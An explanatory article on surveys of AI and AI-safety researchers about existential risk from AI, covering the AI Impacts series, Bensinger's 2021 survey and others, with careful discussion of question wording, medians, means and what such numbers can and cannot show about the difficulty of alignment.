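# Surveys of alignment researchers on existential risk and the difficulty of alignment

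## What these surveys measure and how to read their numbers

In surveys on existential risk, AI researchers estimate how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or a disaster of similar size. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the best-known series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Other researchers have put related questions to much smaller groups who study the dangers of AI for a living. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

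Most of the questions are about outcomes. Few are about the underlying technical problem of how to get a highly capable AI system to do what people want. It is unclear whether high risk estimates mean that respondents think this problem is hard. It is also unclear whether the answers reflect views about its difficulty shared by whole camps of researchers or only scattered individual guesses.

### The basic terms

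*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what the people who build or deploy it intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the problem as getting "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) summarised his argument for respondents before asking them about it. An aligned system is not necessarily a good thing, since a dictator's AI that faithfully does what the dictator intends is aligned in this sense.

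*Alignment difficulty* is how much work, and of what kind, it takes to align highly capable AI. Ordinary product engineering may be enough, or it may take decades of research of a kind nobody has yet worked out, or no amount of work might be enough. A view on difficulty is distinct from a view on how things will turn out. Grace and colleagues asked about difficulty separately in their questionnaire. After the summary of Russell's argument, respondents rated how hard the problem is compared with other problems in AI, a question that did not involve the probability of disaster.

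An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Each survey words this differently. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, asked more broadly about a future whose overall value is "drastically less than it could have been". According to AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues used a much narrower threshold of fewer than 5,000 human survivors in a 2022 forecasting tournament.

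A future in which billions of people live comfortably on Earth but never achieve anything more could well count as a catastrophe under Bensinger's wording, but clearly not under Karger and Tetlock's. One of Bensinger's respondents found the phrase confusing because it could cover both the end of the world and a wonderful future that might have been better still. The respondent gave a number somewhere between the answers those two readings would have produced.

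The surveys also draw on two populations, which overlap somewhat. *Machine-learning authors* are people who have published at leading AI conferences or journals, whatever their interest in safety. *Safety researchers* are people whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI, through technical, governance or strategy research. AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers are probably more willing than others to fill in its survey, but argues that they make up only a small part of the respondents. In 2023, 10.3% of those asked reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and this group should include nearly all the safety researchers.

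These surveys are much better evidence of what researchers believe than of what will happen. People seldom make a career of AI risk unless they already find it worrying, so high risk estimates from safety researchers partly reflect who enters the field. Grace and colleagues point out that machine-learning authors are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that subject experts in other fields have forecast poorly.

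### Why a chance of disaster is not a measure of difficulty

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. That number depends on how hard she thinks alignment is, but also on whether she expects anyone to build very powerful AI, how much effort she expects people to put into aligning it, whether she trusts developers to apply the findings, and what else she thinks could go wrong.

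Comments from Bensinger's respondents illustrate all of these. His *research question* was how likely a drastic loss of value is as a result of humanity not doing enough technical safety research. His *intent question* was how likely such a loss is as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. One respondent gave about 2% to both and explained that these answers did not reflect doubt about whether human-level AI would arrive, which the same person put at roughly 94%. Readers could not have known this from the 2% answers alone. Another respondent gave a slightly higher probability on the intent question than on the research question because the builders might not follow the recommendations from safety research.

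Someone who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the gap. The developer might apply a solution badly or not at all, alignment might always make systems somewhat less capable, so that competition leads developers to neglect it, or the problem might have no solution. The third reason is about the difficulty of alignment, the second only partly, and the first hardly at all, yet the 66% covers all three. A respondent who answered 73% and 70% gave the higher figure on the research question because some dangers from AI have technical remedies but are not failures of alignment.

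Depending on how much effort a question assumes, respondents who think alignment is harder can even give lower risk estimates. Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of a world that had made an enormous effort, for example ten thousand top researchers working on safety for 200 subjective years. Someone who thinks even that effort would fail should give the research question a low answer, as should someone who thinks alignment is trivial, because neither expects more research to change the outcome.

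For example, two hypothetical respondents, Vera and Tomas, might both be sure that somebody will build very powerful AI and both put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10%.

Vera thinks alignment is easy and that ordinary engineering will produce machines that do what their owners want. Her 10% is entirely the risk that the owners use those machines to seize power permanently, so more alignment research would not change her answer.

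Tomas thinks alignment is very hard. He puts the probability of catastrophe at 82% if developers make only a modest effort and at 2% if they make a huge one. He also thinks there is a 90% chance that they will make the huge effort, so his overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 1.8% + 8.2% = 10%.

A survey that collects only the final number would record Vera and Tomas as agreeing, even though Vera's estimate stays at 10% if the huge effort never comes and Tomas's rises to 82%. Such a survey can also make people who agree about the difficulty of alignment look far apart. A colleague who shares all of Tomas's views about the problem, but gives the huge effort only an even chance of happening, would answer 42% where Tomas answers 10%.

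Careful wording can exclude some of these factors. Many of the AI Impacts questions concern *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the *five-outcome question*, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The assumption removes doubt about whether HLMI ever arrives, but the answers still depend on respondents' views about effort, carelessness and misuse.

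### Reading a set of answers

Ten hypothetical respondents give these chances of catastrophe, in per cent: 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 90. Real answers tend to be lopsided in the same way.

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. Ten answers have no single middle one, so the median is halfway between the fifth and the sixth. Here both are 5%, which makes the median 5%.

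The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents. The ten answers add up to 184, so the mean is 18.4%, and seven of the ten respondents gave less than that. Two respondents answered 50% and 90%, which together make up 140 of the 184 points. If both had answered 20% instead, the mean would drop to 8.4% and the median would stay the same.

Both the median and the mean are honest summaries. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and it stays the same whether the worried minority answers 20% or 90%. The mean changes with those answers, so two people in ten can more than double it. A mean far above the median is a sign of a few very high answers.

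The *interquartile range* covers the middle half of the answers. In this set of ten, the middle of the lower five answers is 1% and the middle of the upper five is 20%, so the range is 19 points wide. Statistical programs use slightly different rules for small sets, which can shift the ends a little. Grace and colleagues print only the width. A range from 60% to 79% is also 19 points wide, so a reader needs the median as well.

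A *threshold share* is the proportion of respondents at or above some level. Here four in ten gave at least 10%, but only three in ten gave *more* than 10%, because one person answered exactly 10%. This difference can matter in a real survey, since people like round numbers and many may answer exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues describe the same set of shares as "greater than 10%" in one place and "10% or higher" in another, while Bensinger counted only answers above 10%. A threshold share also doesn't show how far above the threshold people are. It would still be four in ten if the two highest respondents had answered 20%.

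### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

*Dispersion* is how much respondents' answers differ from one another. It is easy to confuse with uncertainty, which is how unsure each respondent is about the outcome. If ten people all say 50%, there is no dispersion, though each of them is as unsure as possible. If five say 0% and five say 100%, everyone is certain and dispersion is at its maximum. The mean and median are 50% in both cases.

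Most questions about catastrophe collect a *point estimate*, a single probability. It shows how likely the respondent thinks the event is, but not how confident they are in that number. Many of Bensinger's respondents said their estimates were shaky or might change with more thought. One instead gave ranges of 10% to 50% on the research question and 10% to 90% on the intent question, and Bensinger left that person off his chart.

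The ideal measure of alignment difficulty would be a *credence distribution*, which is how one person divides belief among several possibilities, such as 50% that alignment is easy, 30% that it is intermediate and 20% that it is hard. Answers to the five-outcome question are also credence distributions, so they give more information than a point estimate, but they cover outcomes rather than levels of difficulty.

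Some researchers doubt that surveys should collect probabilities at all. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that surveys of this kind "mask the uncertainty and diversity" that is normal in science. They instead asked their respondents an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Their criticism seems right when a headline reports only a median, but it is weaker for the full answers to the five-outcome question, which show how each person divided probability among the outcomes. Asking for a single greatest worry also loses information, since a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might still write "misinformation".

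A survey with thousands of respondents can estimate the average answer very precisely even when individual answers vary widely. In 2023 the confidence band around the forecast date for HLMI was narrower than the year before, but Grace and colleagues warn that this came from the larger sample, not from greater agreement among researchers.

A *camp* is a group of researchers who share a view of the problem and reasons for it. Vera and Tomas belong to different camps despite having the same number, and Tomas could share a camp with his gloomier colleague. A cluster of answers around 10% is therefore weak evidence of a shared view, and inferring a group's beliefs about difficulty from point estimates requires extra mathematical assumptions. Answers that form a coherent pattern across several questions, with reasons attached, would be better evidence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk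 and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts to look for those reasons ("P(doom)" is slang for one's probability of catastrophe).

### The surveys

Expert surveys on the future of AI predate the AI Impacts series. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) lists nine from the decade up to 2019. One of these, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), reports the results of a short questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Another, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022), reports a 2019 survey of people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey.

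The table lists the main surveys from 2016 on by the year respondents answered. NeurIPS and ICML are two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondent counts for the AI Impacts series come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That paper describes the 2024 survey as the largest of its time, although the 2023 survey had nearly 1,200 more respondents. Tech Brew (2025) reported the exact count and date (summer 2024) for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues.

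| Year | Survey | Population | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 |
| 2020 | Survey of AI risk scenarios | Safety and governance researchers | 75 |
| 2021 | Bensinger | People working on long-term AI risk | 44 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals | 2,778 |
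| 2024 | AI Impacts | Authors at leading AI conferences and journals | 1,580 |
| 2024 | O'Donovan and colleagues | AI researchers worldwide | 4,260 |

Two kinds of error can affect any of these surveys. A *framing effect* occurs when a question's wording or format changes people's answers, even though the question is about the same thing or nearly the same thing. AI Impacts checks for this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. *Non-response bias* occurs when people who respond hold different opinions from people who don't. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors and heard from 15% of them. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people who were especially worried about AI. AI Impacts puts the response rate for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at 4%, a comparison that favours its own survey.

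The surveys of safety researchers had higher response rates. In 2020, 75 of the 135 people invited replied (56%), and in 2021, 44 of roughly 117 did (about 38%). But these samples are small. With 44 respondents, one person's answer can change the share above a given threshold by more than two percentage points. Bensinger also looked separately at 15 technical safety researchers from named organisations, and in that group one answer can change the share by almost seven points.

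## The first surveys, from 2008 to 2019

Müller and Bostrom recount a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported in 1973. One question was about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Later surveys collected percentages instead.

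### Two polls before 2016

At the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford in July 2008, participants estimated the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports a median estimate of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people in nearly everything. The median was also 5% for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, and lower for every other danger listed, including war (4%) and engineered pandemics (2%). The median for extinction from any cause was 19%.

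The survey was informal. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they don't say how many people took part. People who travel to a conference on global catastrophes probably take such dangers more seriously than most people do.

The 5% estimate also accounts for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligent AI by 2100. A participant who answered 5% and thought it had a 50% chance of being built by then must have put the risk at 10% if it was built.

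In their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. They defined it as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then answered an earlier version of the five-outcome question, in which the worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives the mean probabilities for the best and worst outcomes in each of the four groups.

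| Group | Replies | Extremely good | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 28% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 31% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 24% | 18% |

The overall figure of 18% depends heavily on the mix of groups surveyed. The two conference groups, drawn from events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, gave 115 of the 170 replies. The other two groups, whose members mostly do technical work in AI, averaged about 7%.

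Some people refused to answer because they rejected the premise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, wrote that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". To find out what such people thought, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents by personal email and got three more replies. They compared those replies with the rest only on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so the comparison doesn't show whether non-respondents were less worried.

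### The 2016 AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts set out to survey everyone who had published at NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) or ICML in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted responded, or 21%. The team collected the answers in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals. The questionnaire took about 12 minutes, and respondents were paid.

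To check for non-response bias, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare respondents with a random sample of authors who had not replied. The respondents were somewhat more junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, against 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for the others. Grace and colleagues consider these differences small, but accept that the two groups might still differ in ways they did not measure. An obvious possibility is that the groups differ in their opinions about risk.

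Each person received a random selection of the questions, which let AI Impacts cover many topics in a short questionnaire. A random subset still represents the respondents as a whole, but its answers give less precise estimates. Only 118 people, for instance, answered a question about public misunderstandings of AI. The five-outcome question seems to have gone to everyone. Grace (2017) charts 355 answers to it in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, three more than the paper's count of respondents.

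AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the question. It asked respondents to assume "for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist" and to say "how positive or negative" they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run".

| Kind of impact | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% |
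| On balance good | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% |

Each respondent's five probabilities add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 80% because the middle respondent can differ from one outcome to the next. The column of medians is therefore not a typical researcher's forecast.

The median respondent considered an extremely good outcome four times as likely as an extremely bad one. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), 3% of respondents, or about ten people, gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance. That share had tripled by 2022.

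A median probability is easy to confuse with a share of respondents. AI Impacts contacted 1,634 people, and the median respondent gave a 5% probability of an extreme catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* misreports this as 1,634 experts surveyed, 5% of whom predicted such a catastrophe. As AI Impacts points out, the mistaken version is much less alarming. If one person in twenty expected catastrophe, the median probability could still be zero.

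In her write-up for AI Impacts, Grace called a 5% guess from scientists about their own project "worthy of special note", but acknowledged that it might be a "misuse of small probabilities".

### What the five-outcome format forces

Because the total must be 100%, respondents can put more on the worst outcome only by putting less on the others. Someone with no opinion still has to divide up the 100%, and might give each outcome 20%, which would make them look four times as worried as the median respondent. Some respondents may have answered this way, since a third of those asked in 2016 said they had given little or very little thought to when HLMI would arrive.

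All five outcomes describe AI's overall impact in the long run. A respondent who expects AI to cause a terrible war, followed by centuries of prosperity, could reasonably put that future under "on balance good". Respondents who gave the worst outcome a low probability may therefore still be seriously worried about the nearer future.

The worst outcome category also covers more than extinction. Müller and Bostrom defined "extremely bad" in brackets, whereas the 2016 survey gave only an example. One respondent might have reserved the category for the death of everyone, while another might have included a permanent worldwide dictatorship or something milder. AI Impacts wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the level of badness "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", and it added explicit questions about extinction in 2022.

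The 5% is conditional on HLMI existing at some point. If a respondent gives HLMI only a 40% chance of ever existing, an answer of 5% adds 0.4 × 5% = 2% to her overall probability of an extremely bad future. The 5% from the Oxford conference is not conditional and stops at 2100, so the two figures measure different things.

AI Impacts also told respondents to define HLMI by what machines could do: "think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents had to decide for themselves whether anyone would use such machines, and how carefully.

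Few of the 2016 answers include reasons. The closest are the answers to a question about misunderstandings, in which 74 people described the mistake they thought most important. AI Impacts sorted these comments into overlapping categories. Thirteen people said others underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Eleven said others wrongly expect AI to control or come into conflict with us, and five said others wrongly expect AI to go outside its programming.

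Some respondents rejected the idea of a takeover outright. The comments are too few and short to show how many of the low risk estimates came from a belief that alignment is easy. In 2016, the most common answer to the separate question about difficulty was that the problem is about as hard as others in AI.

### Etzioni's survey of AAAI Fellows

Two months before AI Impacts began collecting answers, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed a more senior group. Etzioni was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI and a critic of Bostrom's warnings. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, people with a long record of contributions to the field.

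The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" (reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 2019). Eighty Fellows answered, a response rate of 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, in an article whose headline said that experts do not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He argued that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

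In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had worked on the AI Impacts survey, objected that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", yet he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. They also pointed to Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which more than half of the most-cited authors who replied had given the two bad outcomes a combined chance of at least 15%.

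Dafoe and Russell are right that a forecast date is not a risk estimate. The AI Impacts respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, so many of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form. Yet their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

Only 20 of the 80 Fellows answered "never", the answer that looks like better evidence for Etzioni because a machine that never exists cannot harm anyone. Even if all 20 had put the risk at zero, the median for the 80 would still have been at least 5% if 41 of the other 60 had given 5% or more. The 20 might also have given an answer above zero to the AI Impacts question, which told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. Etzioni's data are good evidence for the narrower claim that senior AI scientists in 2016 did not expect superintelligence soon.

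### The 2019 survey

In 2019, Baobao Zhang, who had also worked on the 2016 survey, and other colleagues put the five-outcome question to a new sample. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that they wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 (20%) responded. They also wrote again to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 responded. A technical error had left questions out of some new respondents' forms, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. In total, 373 people from the two groups answered the question about outcomes.

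The respondents' median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, down from 5% in 2016, and their mean was 7%. The other medians were close to the earlier ones: 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for neutral and 10% for on balance bad. One respondent in nine put 100% on the two good outcomes combined, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may be a sign of overconfidence.

To compare 2019 with 2016, Zhang and colleagues turned each person's answers into a single score by weighting the outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad. The result was 0.59 in 2019 and 0.52 in 2016, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.08), so it is unclear whether researchers had become less worried. Because this test covers the whole scale, it cannot show whether the drop in the worst category was real.

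The definition of HLMI had also changed. For the new respondents in 2019, "human-level machine intelligence" meant machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This is a lower bar than the "every task" of 2016, and it could affect the risk estimates in either direction. Machines that still fall short on some tasks might be easier to control, but they would also arrive sooner, leaving less time for safety research.

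The people who had answered in 2016 saw the old definition again, which offers a partial check. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of returning and new respondents, so they combined the two groups. But there were at most 84 returning respondents, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The two groups were also made up of different people, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the definition.

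The 2% is therefore weak evidence that researchers changed their minds between 2016 and 2019. AI Impacts asked a new sample the question in 2022, using its original definition, and the median was again 5%.

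## The 2020 and 2021 surveys of safety researchers

AI safety researchers had published few survey results of their own by early 2021, and most of their public estimates came from individuals. For example, in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI by 2070 at about 5%.

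Bensinger thought this was far too low. Commenting on the draft, he argued that people worried about AI tend to publish lower numbers than the field believes. He also repeated his 2017 claim that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Carlsmith replied that this was "in some tension" with his own evidence, at least outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Bensinger worked. Another commenter offered to bet against the claim, and Bensinger decided to check it with a survey.

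### Bensinger's survey of May 2021

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. For OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, he asked a contact inside each organisation to pass it to everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past.

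The contact at OpenAI posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members, told people to reply only if they fitted the description, and guessed how many did. The contact at FHI sent it widely and thought that five to eight recipients might not really fit it. The total of 117 recipients and the response rate of 38% are therefore approximate. The survey was open from 3 to 26 May. Some people received it only on 17 May, but they replied at almost the same rate as earlier recipients.

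Both questions asked about the chance that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been". In the research question, the cause was too little technical safety research; in the intent question, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. Bensinger originally planned to ask only the research question, and only of technical researchers. Two colleagues persuaded him to add the intent question and to include people who work on strategy and forecasting.

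According to a note, the high-effort world in the research question could get 200 years of work from ten thousand researchers well before anyone builds human-level AI. The researchers would be software copies of human brains, and the years would be counted as the copies experience them. The comparison was not with a world that receives a perfect program from God.

Bensinger published all 44 replies without names. One person gave only ranges, which leaves 43 pairs of numbers. Bensinger reported the medians and means, and the other figures in the table are calculated from the published replies.

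| | Research question | Intent question |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 30% |
| Mean | 30% | 40% |
| Middle half of the answers | 10% to 50% | 15% to 63% |
| Lowest and highest | 1.9% and 98% | 2% and 98% |
| Above 10% | 27 of 43 | 34 of 43 |
| 10% or more | 37 of 43 | 39 of 43 |

The answers varied very widely, even though the respondents worked in the same small field and many knew one another's arguments. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who had commented on a draft of the questions, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" in the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #152* (2021). He asked readers not to cite the survey as showing that experts predict a 30% chance of doom.

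Bensinger later cited the last row of the table in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023), writing that 91% of researchers on long-term AI topics at these organisations had given a double-digit answer to the intent question. The 91% represents 39 of the 43 people who gave numbers, but nearly two-thirds of those he contacted never replied. Five people answered exactly 10%, so the share above 10% is 79%. A commenter on the post compared the figure to citing specialists in the philosophy of religion, who are mostly theists, as evidence that most philosophers believe in God. The comparison is fair if someone uses the 91% to describe AI researchers in general. It is weaker against the narrower claim that specialists in AI risk take the risk seriously, though that claim is also less surprising.

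### What the gap between the two answers can mean

On average, respondents' answers were ten points higher on the intent question than on the research question. The gap may look like a measure of how hard they think alignment is, because losses that remain after ten thousand researchers have worked for 200 years would seem to come from a problem that research can't solve.

A little algebra shows what else the gap contains. Let *M* be the probability of a drastic loss because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended, which is the intent answer. Some of this loss would happen even in the world with the huge research effort. Call that part *R*. The effort might also prevent losses that have nothing to do with deployers' intentions, since Bensinger defined technical safety research as work towards outcomes that are "reliably beneficial", which is broader than alignment. Call the probability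 of those other losses *O*. If the different kinds of loss don't overlap, then:

- research answer = *M* − *R* + *O*
- intent answer − research answer = *R* − *O*

The answers show only the difference between *R* and *O*. Nine people gave the same answer to both questions, which might mean that *R* and *O* are both zero or that they are large and cancel out. *R* also covers several different worries. The problem might have no solution, or a solution might exist that developers ignore or lack the resources to use. A reader needs the respondents' comments to tell these worries apart.

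| Research | Intent | Reason the respondent gave | What the gap expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 2% | Low answers don't reflect doubt that human-level AI will arrive | Almost no gap |
| 10% | 50% | The intent answer includes futures in which nobody develops advanced AI | Mostly a different reading of the question |
| 26% | 66% | Developers may not apply a solution, safety may cost too much capability, or no solution may exist | Doubt about developers mixed with a belief about difficulty |
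| 20% | 90% | Technical research is necessary, but much else needs a major effort too | Doubt that technical research is enough |
| 98% | 96% | Someone might deliberately save a tiny part of the future's value | A detail about what counts as a loss |
| 73% | 70% | Some dangers other than misalignment have technical solutions | Dangers outside alignment |

The respondent who answered 10% and 50% reasoned that a future close to the best possible might require advanced AI that does what we want. If nobody ever built such AI, the future would fall far short, and in a loose sense AI systems would have failed to do what people wanted. They added that on the most plausible narrow reading, their answer to the intent question would be more like 15%, which would shrink the gap between their two answers from 40 points to five.

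The gap between 26% and 66% is also 40 points, but it has a quite different source. The comment lists three reasons for it, without estimating how much each contributes.

The clearest example of doubt about developers comes from an OpenAI respondent who answered 15% and 30%. This person imagined the ten thousand researchers handing "some kind of blueprint" to whoever builds the first human-level AI, who might not follow it. The respondent would be much more optimistic if the researchers spent the 200 years building the system themselves. In that case the research answer would rise to about 30%, so the handover accounts for the whole gap between the two answers.

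The two most worried people in the table seem to disagree almost completely about research. One answered 98% to the research question. Our future can be drastically worse than the high-effort world's only if the high-effort world goes fairly well, so this answer implies at least a 98% chance that the huge effort would save much of the future's value. On this view, humanity will almost certainly fail at alignment but could succeed if it tried hard enough. The other, who answered 20% and 90%, is nearly as pessimistic about what will happen but thinks extra technical research would make the difference at most one time in five.

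That inference assumes that people compared the worlds Bensinger described, and some didn't. One MIRI researcher who answered 50% and 70% was picturing alignment research going "much better", not an ideal effort by a whole civilisation. Another respondent, who answered 68% and 63%, counted cases in which some people do enough research but others don't know about it or don't apply it. One reader wondered whether the highest answers came from people who had assumed there would be too little research and then estimated the chance of disaster. Another commenter replied that they knew at least one person working on AI risk who held such a high probability on the question as written.

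Most gaps were small. In 29 of the 43 pairs, the two answers were within ten points of each other, and in five of those the research answer was higher. Five people, each with a gap of 30 points or more, account for half of the difference between the two means, and all five left comments. Three of them are in the table. Of the other two, one answered 20% and 50% because they thought work on deployment was important and it didn't seem to count as technical research. The other answered 15% and 50%, partly because they thought human preferences might be too incoherent for any AI to satisfy reliably.

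Only two of the five people with the largest gaps mentioned that the problem might have no solution. One listed it third among three reasons, and the other was unsure whether it was the kind of loss Bensinger meant. The average gap is therefore poor evidence that safety researchers think alignment is unsolvable. It mostly reflects other worries and different readings of the questions.

Different readings alone could move an answer a long way. Four people said how much theirs would change:

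- from 50% to about 15% on the intent question, if it leaves out futures without advanced AI
- from 56% to 38% on the intent question, if "what the people deploying them wanted" is taken literally, since deployers may want bad things
- from 96% to about 85% on the intent question, if a disaster caused by deployers who simply don't care doesn't count as unintended
- from 15% to about 30% on the research question, if the researchers build the AI themselves

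Each of these shifts is larger than the ten-point gap between the two means. Bensinger noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities left many more substantive comments than those who gave low ones, and he didn't know why. As a result, the survey contains much less of the reasoning of researchers who expect things to go well.

### Bensinger's prediction

To test his 2017 claim, Bensinger looked at the 19 people who named one of the five organisations and said they did technical or strategy research. Eleven of them (58%) answered above 10% on the research question, well below the 80% he had predicted. Ten of the 15 technical researchers (67%) did so. He wrote that the field had probably changed since 2017, but that the result still cast some doubt on his original claim. He added that he should have hedged more when he repeated it.

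Bensinger's prediction failed more narrowly than these percentages suggest, because five of the eight people who didn't exceed 10% had answered exactly 10%. If he had predicted answers of "at least 10%", the count would have been 16 of 19, or 84%, and he would have been right.

Carlsmith's qualification about MIRI was better supported. All five MIRI respondents answered above 10%, compared with six of the other 14 people in the test.

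### Differences between organisations

Twenty-seven people gave an affiliation. The table shows the median answers for each label, calculated from the published replies.

| Affiliation | People | Research question | Intent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | 10 | 10% | 15% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 26% |
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% |
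| None given | 16 | 20% | 35% |

The clearest difference is between MIRI and everyone else. On the intent question, the lowest answer from MIRI was 66%, while the highest from any other named organisation was 63%. Answers to the research question overlapped somewhat, with three people elsewhere going above MIRI's lowest answer of 26%. With only five people from MIRI, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its existence is probably not a coincidence.

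The other rows are much weaker evidence. CHAI's 39% on the research question is the midpoint between one person's answer of 10% and another's of 68%. At FHI, most people gave answers at or near 10% on that question, but two gave answers close to 50%. Open Philanthropy's median on the intent question would have changed noticeably if one of its four respondents had not taken part.

Nobody listed DeepMind as their affiliation, and it is impossible to tell whether its researchers ignored the survey or left the field blank. People who had left OpenAI could have written "OpenAI", something else or nothing. Bensinger's 2023 post describes part of this group as "what would become Anthropic", but the table has no row for that company.

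Bensinger also checked whether staff at MIRI, his employer, had been especially likely to reply. MIRI made up 17 of the roughly 117 recipients (15%) and five of the 27 respondents who named an affiliation (19%). Those shares are close, which is mildly reassuring. But up to 12 more MIRI researchers could be among the 17 respondents who named no organisation, and if all 12 were, MIRI would make up 39% of all respondents. Five of those 17 answered 70% or more on the intent question, as high as most of the answers from MIRI.

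Respondents' answers may also be related to the type of work they did. The ten who said they did only strategy or governance research had medians of 12% and 16.5% on the two questions. The 26 who did only technical research had medians of 22.5% and 35%, which fall to 20% and 30% without the respondents who said they worked at MIRI. Ten strategy researchers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is relevant when comparing these results with a survey from the previous year, which included more people from governance organisations.

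### The 2020 survey of risk scenarios

In August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 safety and governance researchers and received 75 replies. They published a summary in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and kept the full results private.

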